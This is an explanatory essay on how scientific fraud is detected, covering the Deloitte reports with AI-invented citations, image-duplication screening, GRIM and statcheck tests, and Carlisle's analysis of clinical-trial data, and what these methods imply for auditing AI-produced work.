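# What scientific fraud detection teaches about third-party auditing of AI outputs

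## What fraud checkers do, and what it means to audit AI output

Scientific fraud detection is the search for published research with fabricated or altered data, images or sources. Journals and universities do part of this work, and outside readers, statisticians and screening software do much of the rest. Auditing AI output is a similar but newer task. It means checking a paper, report, analysis, program or mathematical proof written wholly or largely by an AI system. A third-party audit is a check by someone other than the work's producer or customer. AI systems now produce such work faster than people can read it, and scientists, governments and companies act on it.

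Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, such as suspended payments. The 237-page report, dated 4 July 2025, cost about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague, the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book that was outside her field and that he had never heard of. Rudge knew at once that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret", according to Paoli (2025) in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (the title gives the price in US dollars).

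Rudge went to the press, and on 22 August the Australian Financial Review sent the government a list of four suspect works, in an enquiry that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released. Burton Crawford had confirmed that two books listed under her name did not exist. A law journal article by another author could not be traced, and the fourth item was a real article under the wrong title. Five days later the newspaper asked about a quotation from a judge that Deloitte had attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order, which has no such paragraphs. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reported that a revised version of the report appeared on the department's website in October, with more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes deleted. Deloitte repaid its last instalment of A$97,587, which was 22%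 of the fee.

Deloitte told the Department of Finance in a letter that its staff had used generative AI for two publishing tasks at the end of the project: shortening a summary of a court case, and completing the source list and draft citations in the house style. The firm had also used AI, with the client's consent, to analyse the computer code under review. Rudge argued that this made the recommendations untrustworthy, while Deloitte and the department maintained that the findings stood. The false footnotes are a good reason to doubt the care that went into the rest of the work, but only re-running the code analysis would show whether it was right.

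### Six steps, and where they fail

A successful check in science goes through the same steps as Rudge's did:

1. A trace exists. A trace is a checkable mark that fabrication leaves in a document, such as a repeated image, an impossible average or a book that no library holds.
2. Someone looks at it.
3. A person confirms that it means what it seems to mean.
4. That person reports the finding.
5. A body with authority over the document decides what to do.
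6. Someone corrects the record where later readers will see it.

A fabricated document leads to a corrected record only if every step succeeds, so most can go uncorrected even when no single step looks especially weak. If each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 26% of fabricated documents (0.8⁶) lead to a correction.

Traces of fraud become less useful as the tools that leave them are replaced. In *Detection or Deception*, Gerhard describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac built software to find "tortured phrases", the odd wording that an older paraphrasing tool substituted for scientific terms ("bosom disease" for breast cancer). These phrases had been useful against paper mills, businesses that mass-produce fabricated or worthless papers and sell authorship of them, but ChatGPT could write fluent text without them.

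Often nobody is assigned to check published research for fabrication. Much of the work falls to sleuths, who do it on their own initiative and usually unpaid. The cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne became one in 2015, when she noticed several separate groups publishing on a gene that she had cloned in the 1990s and that hardly anyone had cared about since. As Gerhard recounts, Byrne read the methods sections and found errors in the nucleotide sequences, the strings of genetic letters the experiments depended on. Further searching turned up many more such papers. Byrne and Rudge both succeeded because a specialist who could spot the problem happened to read the paper, which is a poor basis for a system. Without such a reader, most fabrications get through. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations pass the moderators of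 arXiv, a large server for preprints (papers posted before peer review), though those moderators don't set out to audit reference lists. Peer review also misses most of them. Of the nonexistent citations that the team traced from biology preprints to the journal versions, 85.3% were still there.

To confirm a problem, a checker has to distinguish fabrication, fraud and honest error, which can look alike on the page. A fabrication is a result reported for work that was never done, or a source that does not exist. Fraud is fabrication or manipulation that somebody commits knowingly. An honest error is a mistake made without intent to deceive, such as a mislabelled image or a mistyped year. A checker can seldom tell which of these occurred from a trace alone. Dror Kolodkin-Gal, who founded the image-checking company Proofig AI, told Gerhard that the software "is not the judge" and that editors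 and authors must make the final decision.

A confirmed finding still needs somebody with the power to act on it. *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that a Canadian watchdog concluded it could not investigate a C$1.6 million government report by Deloitte. A body that has the power may also decline to use it against the author, so even a detailed allegation should not be treated as a ruling. *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes how Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case over alleged hallucinated references (citations, invented by a language model, of works that do not exist) in a professor's book.

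Journals correct the record in several ways. A correction fixes part of a paper and leaves the rest in place. An expression of concern is a public notice that the journal has serious doubts about a paper, often while an investigation is still running. A retraction is a public notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. In a recent example from Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a journal retracted a study by Dan Ariely of Duke University after sleuths found signs of data tampering.

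Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. He told 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机*) that journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references at the time of the audit.

Government reports have no equivalent of a retraction notice. When the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) with Deloitte's revised version, the report's web page mentioned only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Readers could not tell from that notice that some of the sources had never existed. In February 2026 the department replaced the corrected report with another version.

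### Producer, customer and third party

Three parties had a chance to catch the invented book, and the two with the best access missed it.

As the producer, Deloitte had the drafts, the source list and the people who had typed the prompts. In a letter of 2 September, it stated that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with company policy and had caught some errors but not all. Six weeks later its chief executive sent the client a letter of apology, in which Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and an outsider cannot tell which is closer to the truth. A producer's own check can be the most thorough of all, because the producer sees everything, but other people usually have to take it on trust.

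The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations came closer than it realised to catching the faulty references before delivery. Emails it released show that a staff member sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" on 1 July, three days before the report was delivered. Nine of the twelve items were broken links in the footnotes. Six of those were typing errors (a stray space in a web address), and the other three led to missing pages. So somebody had clicked on the links but treated the dead ones as formatting problems. After the newspaper's enquiry, the department checked the references one by one and marked each "Accurate" or "Review required", with notes such as "Unable to find". This took no special skill or access, and the department could have done it in July.

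Customers can also have reasons not to check the work closely. They have paid for it, they may already have acted on it, and a flawed report embarrasses them as well as the supplier. In the Canadian case, Brake obtained internal emails showing that Deloitte had helped draft the government's response to his news outlet's investigation.

Rudge, the third party, had only the public document. He had no contract to enforce and no right to ask for files, so he could apply pressure only through publicity, which was enough to make the other parties act. *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) reports that the Department of Finance admitted it discovered the errors through media reports. This is an Australian Greens party release, but it recounts testimony at a Senate hearing.

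The same thing happened a year later in Western Australia, with a A$166,000 Deloitte study on merging three universities. This time the firm disclosed in the report that it had used generative AI to gather research, summarise and proofread, but the report still contained made-up references. *Revise and resubmit* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes how "internet sleuths" spotted errors, starting with a post on Reddit. Deloitte called the errors minor. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) relates that Guardian Australia then went through the appendix and found two costs that add up to A$659 million beside a printed total of A$399 million. Nothing public shows that AI caused the wrong total, but the false references had given reporters a reason to check the arithmetic. The state had first asked only for a corrected report, but now began to press for its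 money back.

### How AI fabrication differs from human fraud

People who invent data do it to gain something, such as a publication, a promotion or a fee. That motive helps checkers decide where to look, since the invented part tends to be the part that makes the paper succeed. Fear of losing a career also holds some people back. A language model may fabricate with no intent and no fear of punishment. It produces text that fits the context, and a plausible citation fits whether or not the work exists. Topaz described fabricated citations with correct formatting, the names of real and well-known researchers, a title on the right subject and a sensible date. He had once used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing the risk, checked every citation, but a journal editor still queried one that turned out to be the chatbot's invention.

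Fabrication without a motive can turn up anywhere, even where it helps nobody. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a few reckless authors account for most nonexistent citations and found that they do not. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references matched no known work rose by only 0.1 percentage points over the study period, while the share with some unmatched references, but no more than a tenth, rose by 3.6 points. The typical case is an otherwise ordinary paper with a few false sources. Penalties can still apply to people who pass such work on, but many of them can truthfully say they did not know, so a rule that punishes only fraud will miss them. A paper mill that uses a model on purpose still commits fraud in the traditional sense.

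The other difference, which helps the checker, is that an AI system's work can be recorded in full. Investigators of human fraud often face missing notebooks and failing memories, and they can never replay what the suspect did at the bench. An AI system works through text and files, and its user can keep all of them: the prompt, the documents supplied, each intermediate step and the raw output. Rudge had to infer from a strange title that the tool used for the Deloitte report had added works. An auditor with the log of the citation job could have compared the source list given to the tool with the citations it produced and marked every addition, which takes minutes and involves no guessing about intent.

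Such a record helps only if somebody keeps it and lets others see it. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that, as a safeguard, its in-house AI platform runs in a private cloud so that prompts and responses stay confidential. This protects the firm's clients, but it also keeps out any third-party auditor. A log also doesn't cover what people did around the model, such as which outputs they discarded before saving the one they liked.

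### Why most flags can be false

Checkers who move from one suspicious document to thousands need a test, usually software. How useful its flags are depends on three numbers. Recall is the share of fabricated items that the test flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are fabricated. The base rate is the share of all items that are fabricated.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 documents are fabricated, and a test catches 90% of the fabricated ones but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

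| | Fabricated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The test flags 670 documents, of which 180 are fabricated, so its precision is 27%. Nearly three out of four accusations would be wrong, from a test that sounds excellent. The reason is that the sound documents outnumber the others 49 to 1, and a small slice of a very large group outweighs most of a small one. At a base rate of 20% the same test flags 1,800 fabricated documents and 400 sound ones, and its precision is 82%. In general, with recall *r*, base rate *b* and a false-alarm rate *f* among sound documents:

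precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In the 2% case, reducing false alarms would improve precision much more than increasing recall. By the formula, perfect recall would raise precision only from 27% to 29%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.2% would raise it to about 90%.

Another way to raise precision is to run a second check on only the flagged documents, 27% of which are fabricated. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it leaves about 162 fabricated documents and 25 sound ones, a precision of 87%, but misses another 18 fabricated ones. Having a person confirm each finding can raise precision in the same way. The calculation doesn't hold if the person just trusts the software or makes the same mistakes, because then the errors are no longer independent.

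Topaz's team had more than 125 million references to check, and Topaz called false alarms the project's hardest technical problem. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would have produced about 125,000 wrong flags. Topaz put the rate of fabricated references in early 2026, the highest in the audit, at 56.9 per 10,000 papers. Even if that rate had held for every paper in the set, there would have been only about 14,000 fabricated references. The team therefore verified references in several successive stages, including a first screening by a language model and validation of the results by independent human reviewers.

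In real use, nobody knows the base rate in advance, and a count of flags does not reveal it. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from a change over time. Some references had always failed to match any database, because of typing errors or obscure sources, and their share held steady until late 2022. The researchers attributed the rise above that share to language models. Their method estimates how many citations are hallucinated but does not identify which ones, so auditors can use it to judge how far to trust a flag but not to accuse any single paper. They can also use it to decide where to look first. Among manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, the estimated rate reached 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate among those they accepted.

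## Finding duplicated and manipulated images

Copied images have probably exposed more fabrication in biomedicine than any other sign of fraud. Much of the field's evidence is photographic, and one of the most common images is the western blot, a picture that shows which proteins a sample contains. Each sample runs down its own column, called a lane, and a protein appears as a dark band across it. An author who never ran an experiment, or who disliked the result, can copy a band from another picture and relabel it.

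A checker can find such a copy using only the published paper, and can convince others by putting the two images side by side. The match is seldom due to chance, because real bands have ragged edges and sit among specks and smudges, and two separate photographs will not share all of them. When *32-year-old blogger’s research forces Harvard Medical School affiliate to retract 6 papers* (Johnson, 2024) reported her results, the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik had spent about ten years looking for copies. By her own tally, journals had retracted 1,133 articles and corrected 1,017 because of her work.

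### The 2016 survey

Bik, Casadevall and Fang screened 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014 to estimate how common the problem is (*The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, 2016). They picked papers containing the term "Western blot" but examined every photographic image in them, including microscope pictures and photos of animals. They also examined plots from flow cytometry, a method that measures cells one by one, but left out bar charts and line graphs.

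Bik first screened the papers alone, by eye, using only an ordinary image viewer to adjust colour and brightness. Her two co-authors then independently reviewed what she found, and a paper counted only if all three agreed, which they did for 90.4% of the papers she flagged. That left 782 papers, or 3.8% of those screened, with at least one inappropriate duplication.

Bik and her co-authors called a duplication "inappropriate" when the same picture stood for different experiments, but not when one control image was shown twice for the same experiment. This choice makes a large difference to the measured rate. An earlier study of 120 papers from three cancer journals had reported duplications in 24.2% of them, many of which Bik and her co-authors considered harmless. When they screened 427 papers from the same journals by their own rule, they found inappropriate duplications in 6.8%.

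They sorted the 782 papers into three categories, placing each paper under the most serious problem it contained. (A panel is a single picture within a figure.)

| Category | What the images show | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple duplication | The same panel appears twice under different labels | 230 | 29.4% |
| Duplication with repositioning | Two images overlap after a shift, a rotation or a mirror flip | 356 | 45.5% |
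| Duplication with alteration | Someone has copied bands, lanes or cells within or between images, or covered part of an image with a patch | 196 | 25.1% |

The survey's best-known claim is that at least half of the problem papers had features that suggested deliberate manipulation. The researchers inferred this from the type of duplication, since they had no way to establish intent. A simple duplication can result from inserting the wrong file, whereas rotating an image or pasting in a band usually takes a conscious decision. Repositioning and alteration together make up 71% of the cases, but some of the repositioned images could still be honest mistakes, because a researcher who photographs one slide twice and mislabels a file will also publish two overlapping pictures.

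Later experience at one journal suggested more error and less fraud. Bik, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis and correction of inappropriate image duplication*, followed up 59 affected papers in *Molecular and Cellular Biology* and concluded that most of the duplications came from mistakes in preparing figures, although about a tenth of the papers were retracted. But journals often depend on the authors for an explanation, and an author who faked a figure has a reason to call it a mistake, so the true share of deliberate cases is still uncertain.

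The survey also helps checkers decide where to look next. Bik and colleagues screened 2,425 other papers by researchers listed first or last on 559 flagged papers, and 11.1% of these also contained duplications. That is about three times the rate in the main survey, so a checker who finds one bad figure should read the rest of that author's work. Rates also varied by journal, from 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which was already inspecting figures before publication, to 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*. Some of this gap may exist because the journals print different numbers of images per paper.

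The researchers expected their 3.8% figure to be an underestimate. They compared images only within each paper, so they could not detect images that an author had reused from an earlier paper, and they could not count the duplications that Bik missed.

### How matching software works

A paper with 30 panels contains 435 pairs, which a patient person can compare by eye, though with difficulty. Checking the same 30 panels against a database of 75 million images would take more than two billion comparisons. Bik worked by eye until around 2020 but now uses the commercial programs Imagetwin and Proofig, which both companies let her use for free, as she discloses in Science Integrity Digest's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

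The companies' exact algorithms are proprietary, but image matching generally goes like this:

1. The program extracts the figures from the document and cuts them into panels.
2. It turns each panel into a compact numerical description. Keypoint methods pick out distinctive spots, such as the corner of an odd-shaped band, and describe the surroundings of each in numbers that change little if someone rotates, resizes or brightens the image. Dense methods describe every small patch instead.
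3. It searches for close matches between these descriptions within a figure, then between the figures of the paper, then in a database of published images.
4. It checks the geometry. A few similar spots mean little, but if dozens of them line up after one and the same shift, flip or rotation, the two areas probably come from one original.
5. It displays the matching areas to a person, who decides what they mean.

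Biomedical images are hard for this method because much of their content is repetitive. *BioTamperNet* (2026), which introduces a new detection model, reports that dense matching beats keypoint matching on real duplications from retracted papers. One existing method raised many false alarms because it misclassified the normal texture of biomedical images as tampering.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) tried Imagetwin on all 15 of its journals for a year from March 2023. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff checked Imagetwin's flags. An image specialist first looked at each one. If the match still seemed real, the specialist overlaid the two images in Photoshop and subtracted one from the other pixel by pixel. Identical pixels give zero, which displays as black, so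 a true copy shows up as a black area. Staff wrote to authors only about problems that remained after these checks, and asked for the original data where necessary.

Of 2,627 accepted manuscripts screened, 248 had confirmed duplications. Most of their authors had an innocent explanation, such as a placeholder image that nobody had replaced. In six cases the authors could not explain the problem or produce the data, and the journals withdrew their acceptance.

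Among the manuscripts that Imagetwin screened, 9.4% contained duplicated images. Chaturvedi and colleagues report a rate of 3.9% because they divided the 248 manuscripts with duplications by all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, most of which Imagetwin never screened. They conclude that duplication has not risen since the 2016 survey, but that survey counted only papers that Bik had examined, so the 9.4% rate is the fairer comparison. The pilot cannot show whether duplication has become more common or whether the software finds more of it than a person does.

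### People and software compared

For *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* (2023), Sholto David, a biologist and experienced sleuth, checked the journal's 715 papers with relevant images, first by eye and then with the software Imagetwin. He found inappropriate duplications in 115 of them (16%), including 41 he had missed by eye. His search by eye therefore caught 64% of the known cases, and a smaller share of all cases if both searches missed some. The software was also two to three times faster, according to Library Learning Space's *An algorithm that takes just seconds to scan a paper*.

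The Publication Plan's *Image duplication in scientific papers* (2024) presented this as AI outperforming humans, which is generous because David judged the software's flags himself. His second pass therefore compared a person using software with the same person working without it. He also didn't report the number of false alarms. Rittman, Tatarian and Gabrielson, in *PREreview of A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, asked for examples of false positives and recommended that at least one more person check the hits. The ASM pilot likewise reports the problems that staff confirmed but not the number of flags they dismissed. The literature still seems to lack an independently measured false-alarm rate for Imagetwin or Proofig, so nobody outside the companies can work out how likely an unchecked flag is to be correct.

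A larger project used a database to find images that overlapped between papers, which the 2016 survey could not have detected. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues set out to review treatments for brain injury after a type of stroke. They became suspicious when they found hundreds of compounds that supposedly worked in animals, although doctors have no effective treatment for patients. They dropped the review and, with Imagetwin's cooperation, checked the images in all 608 papers instead. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (2025) reports image problems in 239 papers, including 133 with an image that overlapped with one in a different paper.

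Even so, the team found some duplications by eye that Imagetwin had missed. Aquarius and colleagues also note that the program can miss a duplication in a full PDF but find it in a single high-resolution image from the same paper, or the reverse. Imagetwin's database grew from 50 to 75 million images during the project and its algorithm kept changing, so the team had to scan the papers several times. An auditor who reports a clean scan should therefore state the date of the scan and the kind of file scanned.

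General-purpose AI models did poorly at this task in early 2026. *THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on pairs of panels, asking whether one was a copy of the other and how the forger had changed it. GPT-5, the best model overall, scored 33% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Its score fell from 38% when the copy had one change to 17% when it had three. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these numbers are out of date.

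### The Dana-Farber papers

David's best-known case concerns the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, a Harvard Medical School affiliate in Boston. In January 2024, *Dana-Farberications at Harvard University* (David, 2024) presented suspicious images from more than 30 papers by four of the institute's senior scientists, including its chief executive. Much of the evidence was already public on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published papers, under a pseudonym if they wish. Bik and several pseudonymous commenters had been posting about some of these papers for up to ten years. David added his own findings, some made with Imagetwin's help, and collected everything in one place.

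Many of the examples were western blots. In some, the edges of supposedly different bands matched so closely that David concluded someone had copied and pasted a single band. In another blot, a rectangle copied from a nearby lane covered whatever had been there. One paper on bone marrow cells from patients and volunteers had three duplications in its first figure. Another showed scans of mice at different times and under different treatments, but David argued that most of the figure consisted of the same few mice with new labels. He told readers to compare the positions of the tails, feet and fur, and the specks of noise around the animals. Two live mice might lie in similar poses, but the random noise in two separate scans would not match.

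A reader objected in the comments that one of the scientists had published about 300 papers, with perhaps 6,000 panels in total, so 30 bad panels would be an error rate of only 0.5%. That is a reasonable defence against a charge based on misplaced panels, since anyone who handles thousands of files will mix up a few. But a filing error cannot make a band appear several times within one blot.

Johnson reported that, three weeks after the post, Dana-Farber was seeking six retractions and 31 corrections, and said that it had already been looking into some of the problems. In December 2025, it settled a federal fraud case that David had brought as a whistleblower. According to the US Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*, the institute acknowledged in the settlement that 14 publications contained misrepresented or duplicated images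 and data. The publications reused images for different conditions, mice or time points, or rotated, magnified or stretched them.

David could check only what the journals had printed. He said that biology has moved towards genomic methods, which are harder to check, and wondered what errors the raw data might contain.

### Images with no original

Matching software compares an image with other images, so a newly generated picture has no match for it to find. Proofig searches millions of openly available images but not those behind paywalls. Its founder, Kolodkin-Gal, told Gerhard that this gap matters less than it seems, because paper mills no longer need old pictures and will make new ones with AI. Proofig has added a detector for generated images.

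A detector of AI-generated images has no original to compare against, so it has to rely on statistical differences between generated and real pictures. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested three free general-purpose detectors on 48 blots he had made with ChatGPT in May 2024 and 48 real ones from 2015. The best, Is It AI?, caught 96% of the fakes but also flagged 46% of the real blots. If one blot in 200 were generated, only about 1% of the blots it flagged would be fake. Cropping the images from four lanes to two was enough to reduce the share of fakes it caught to 58%.

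Image generators have improved since then. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 52 published images of western blots and mouse tumours and had ChatGPT Images 2.0 reverse the apparent result while keeping the look of the original. Plain-language instructions were enough, usually after five to ten attempts. The team showed the real and altered images to 24 researchers with PhDs, all active peer reviewers. The reviewers judged 38.5% of the altered images and 38.5% of the real ones to be fake, so they did no better than chance at telling them apart.

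The detectors did somewhat better. Given a random fake and a random real image, the best detector in the test, AI or Not, rated the fake as more suspicious 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Is It AI? scored 73% on this measure, compared with 90% in Gosselin's test two years earlier, although the two sets of images differ too much to attribute the whole drop to better generators.

Luo and colleagues discarded the failed forgeries before the test, so their results apply to a forger who keeps trying until the image looks right, as a real one would. Luo and colleagues did not test Proofig's detector or any other designed for scientific images, which might do better. Matching software might also have linked some of their fakes to the published figures they were made from, but it could not do that for an image generated from scratch.

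Chemistry may have the same problem with spectra, the graphs that chemists use to identify a substance from how it interacts with light or other radiation. Forgers used to assemble fake spectra from pieces of real ones in graphics software, which left repeated segments that sleuths could find. For Better Science's *How AI will end science fraud* (2026) reports that a pseudonymous sleuth, Dayo Maor, has found signs of AI-generated spectra in published work. It warns that AI tools can now produce convincing research data, including raw data. These are one blog's allegations against a named researcher, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is. The blog also notes that checkers can train AI to find very small duplications in spectra, but this helps only when forgers still copy parts of existing spectra.

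Duplication was such a good sign of fraud because copying used to be the easy way to fake a picture. Making a new and convincing blot took skill and time, and most forgers did not bother. An image generator removes the need for both, so a check that relies on careless reuse stops working when forgers use one. Matching software is still worth running on the decades of papers already in print, and on new work by careless authors. But for AI output, a scan that finds no duplication is very weak evidence that anyone did the experiment.

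A better check is to trace the picture to its source. If an AI system drew a chart by running code on a data file, an auditor can rerun the code and compare the result. Checking a photograph requires the original file, and Luo and colleagues recommend that journals demand uncropped raw images and inspect their metadata. If forgers can generate raw files too, the auditor will need to get the file from the instrument or the facility that runs it, because the author's copy could also be fake.

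## Testing whether reported numbers are possible

Most of the evidence in a paper is numerical, and the numbers depend on one another. An average depends on how many people answered the question. A p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, depends on the test statistic printed beside it. Someone who invents the figures one at a time can make them inconsistent without noticing, and a reader can detect the inconsistency using only the paper and some arithmetic.

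### Averages and p-values

The simplest such check is the GRIM (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means) test. Suppose 25 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7. Their answers add up to a whole number, so the average must be a whole number divided by 25. A total of 86 gives 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48. No total gives 3.47, so a paper that reports an average of 3.47 for 25 people contains a mistake.

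To test an average, a checker multiplies it by the number of people (3.47 × 25 = 86.75), divides the whole numbers on either side (86 and 87) by 25, and sees whether either result rounds to the reported average.

The test gets weaker as the sample grows. With *N* people, only about *N* of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so an invented average has a one-in-four chance of passing for 25 people and a four-in-five chance for 80. From 100 people upwards, every ending is possible and the test can't rule out any average, unless the paper reports a third decimal. Averaging several questions per person weakens the test in the same way, because 25 people answering four questions each supply 100 answers.

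The test's two inventors tried it on 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals, 71 of which reported averages that it could check. Of these 71, 36 had at least one impossible average and 16 had several. The inventors asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine datasets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error. Three of the nine articles needed extensive corrections.

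A failed GRIM test is good evidence of an error, but weak evidence of fabrication. If six of the 25 people skipped the question and the paper didn't mention it, 3.47 becomes possible, since 66/19 is 3.474. The test also assumes that answers are whole numbers, so half-point answers can make a correct average fail. Rounding can cause a false alarm too. If 16 people's answers total 114, the average is exactly 7.125, which some programs print as 7.13 and others as 7.12.

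A related tool called GRIMMER extends this idea to measures of spread. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes another, SPRITE, which works backwards from summary figures to datasets that could have produced them. If the only datasets that fit are absurd, the checker has reason to question the authors.

Statcheck does a similar job for p-values. The program reads test results from the text of a paper and recalculates them. In a result such as "t(28) = 2.20, p = .01", the 28 degrees of freedom and the test statistic of 2.20 give a p-value of about .036, so at least one of the three printed numbers must be wrong. Statcheck raises false alarms when authors used a one-sided test, which halves the p-value, or adjusted the p-value for the number of tests they ran. It also needs results in psychology's standard format, so it misses many that appear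 in tables.

### Comparing the groups in a trial

In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides which patients get which treatment. Any difference between the groups at the start, in age or weight for example, is due to chance, and statisticians know how large such differences should be. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist at Torbay Hospital in England, built a test on this. For each measurement taken before treatment, he calculates a p-value for the difference between the groups, then combines these into one p-value for the trial. Among genuine trials, the combined values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about one in 100 below 0.01. A very low value means the groups differ too much, and a value very close to 1 means they are too alike. People who invent patients often make the groups too alike because they underestimate how much real groups vary.

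Carlisle used the method to screen 5,087 published trials. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Data in dozens of clinical trials may have been ‘deliberately falsified’* reported that more than 80 had extreme values. The best-known case was PREDIMED, an influential trial of the Mediterranean diet, whose combined p-value was below 10⁻²¹. The *New England Journal of Medicine* investigated, and the trial's authors retracted the paper and published a corrected version. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) attributes all of his earlier finds except PREDIMED to deceit by authors.

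Critics of the method object mainly to its assumptions. It combines the p-values as if they were independent, but tall patients also tend to be heavy, so one chance difference in height can count two or three times. Some trials also balance the groups on purpose, for example by age, which makes them more alike than chance would. And authors sometimes mislabel the standard error (the uncertainty of the average) as the standard deviation (the spread among patients). For example, if two groups of 25 have average ages of 54 and 56 and a true standard deviation of 10, the p-value for the difference is about 0.48. If the paper reports the standard error of 2 as the standard deviation, the p-value falls below 0.001 and an ordinary trial looks suspicious.

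Carlisle partly addresses these problems by calculating each p-value in more than one way and keeping the one closest to 0.5, the least suspicious, and by running simulations where the printed figures are too coarse. He also says that no p-value proves fabrication and that a low one is only a reason to investigate. These precautions don't remove the problem of related measurements. Among 526 trials that he later checked as an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, 25 had a combined p-value below 0.01, whereas independent measurements would have produced about five.

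The baseline test's misses mattered more than its false alarms. Carlisle eventually found false data in 73 of those 526 trials, but 61 of the 73 had passed the test at that threshold, so it flagged about 16% of the cases he knew of. He found most of the rest by examining the authors' spreadsheets.

### What access to patients' data is worth

Carlisle's study of the 526 trials, submitted between February 2017 and March 2020, is the best evidence available on how much a checker gains from raw data. He had a spreadsheet with one row per patient for 153 of the trials, and only the manuscript and related documents for the other 373. He called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were bad enough that a journal would have retracted it after publication.

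| What Carlisle could see | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual patients' data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| No individual data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

A typical paper gave him about ten averages from the start of the trial to check, whereas the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells in which to look for patterns. He coloured cells by value to show repeats, sorted the rows in different ways, looked at the final digits alone, and recalculated the paper's averages. In one trial the journal had already published, he found copied blocks of patients only after sorting the 536 rows by age, height and weight. Without a spreadsheet, he could find problems only if the authors had been careless. One manuscript reported 32 rates that all had even numerators. The chance of that is about one in four billion if odd and even numbers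 are equally likely. In another manuscript, 21 of 23 p-values were wrong.

Carlisle's "false data" category includes impossible values and wrong calculations as well as fabrication, and he counted them whether or not the authors knew. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes the 26% of trials he labelled "zombie" as having fabricated data, but that label also covers incompetence. Carlisle's own paper fails a consistency check, since it gives 73 trials with false data in most places and 74 in one.

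Carlisle did not choose the 153 trials at random, so the 44% is also not the rate of false data in medical research. Until March 2019, he asked for data only when something looked suspicious, which happened for 16 of 314 trials. After that, the journal asked every author from seven countries that submitted many trials: Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, add that the journal also asked for data from any trial it had provisionally accepted. In this second period, Carlisle had spreadsheets for 137 of 212 trials.

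Leaving out the 16 suspicious trials barely changes the result, since 59 of the remaining 137 (43%) had false data. The choice of countries is harder to correct for, but Carlisle's figures allow a comparison within each country. He had spreadsheets for 8 of the 47 Chinese trials in the first period and 48 of the 49 in the second, and the share in which he found false data rose from 9% to 47%. For India, he had spreadsheets for none of the trials in the first period and 13 of the 17 in the second, and the share rose from 4% to 41%. Authors in both countries probably did not suddenly become so much less honest or careful. Across all submissions, with or without spreadsheets, the rate rose from 4% to 29%. That sevenfold increase is a fairer estimate of how much access to the data improved detection than the gap between 2% and 44%.

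The choice of countries probably affected the "zombie" rate. In the second period Carlisle also had spreadsheets for 29 trials from outside the seven countries. He found false data in 12 of them, about the same share as elsewhere, but judged only one to be a zombie. These 29 trials may have been better than average, because many had presumably got as far as provisional acceptance. Carlisle thinks his results are representative of most journals, but a journal that receives a different mix of trials shouldn't expect a quarter of them to be fatally flawed.

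Another weakness is that Carlisle made all the judgements himself, knowing which country each trial came from. He asks whether early finds made him look harder at Chinese and Egyptian submissions. He also missed things. In one spreadsheet, he didn't notice repeated sequences until the paper's fourth revision. The authors then said that an uncredited medical student had invented the data.

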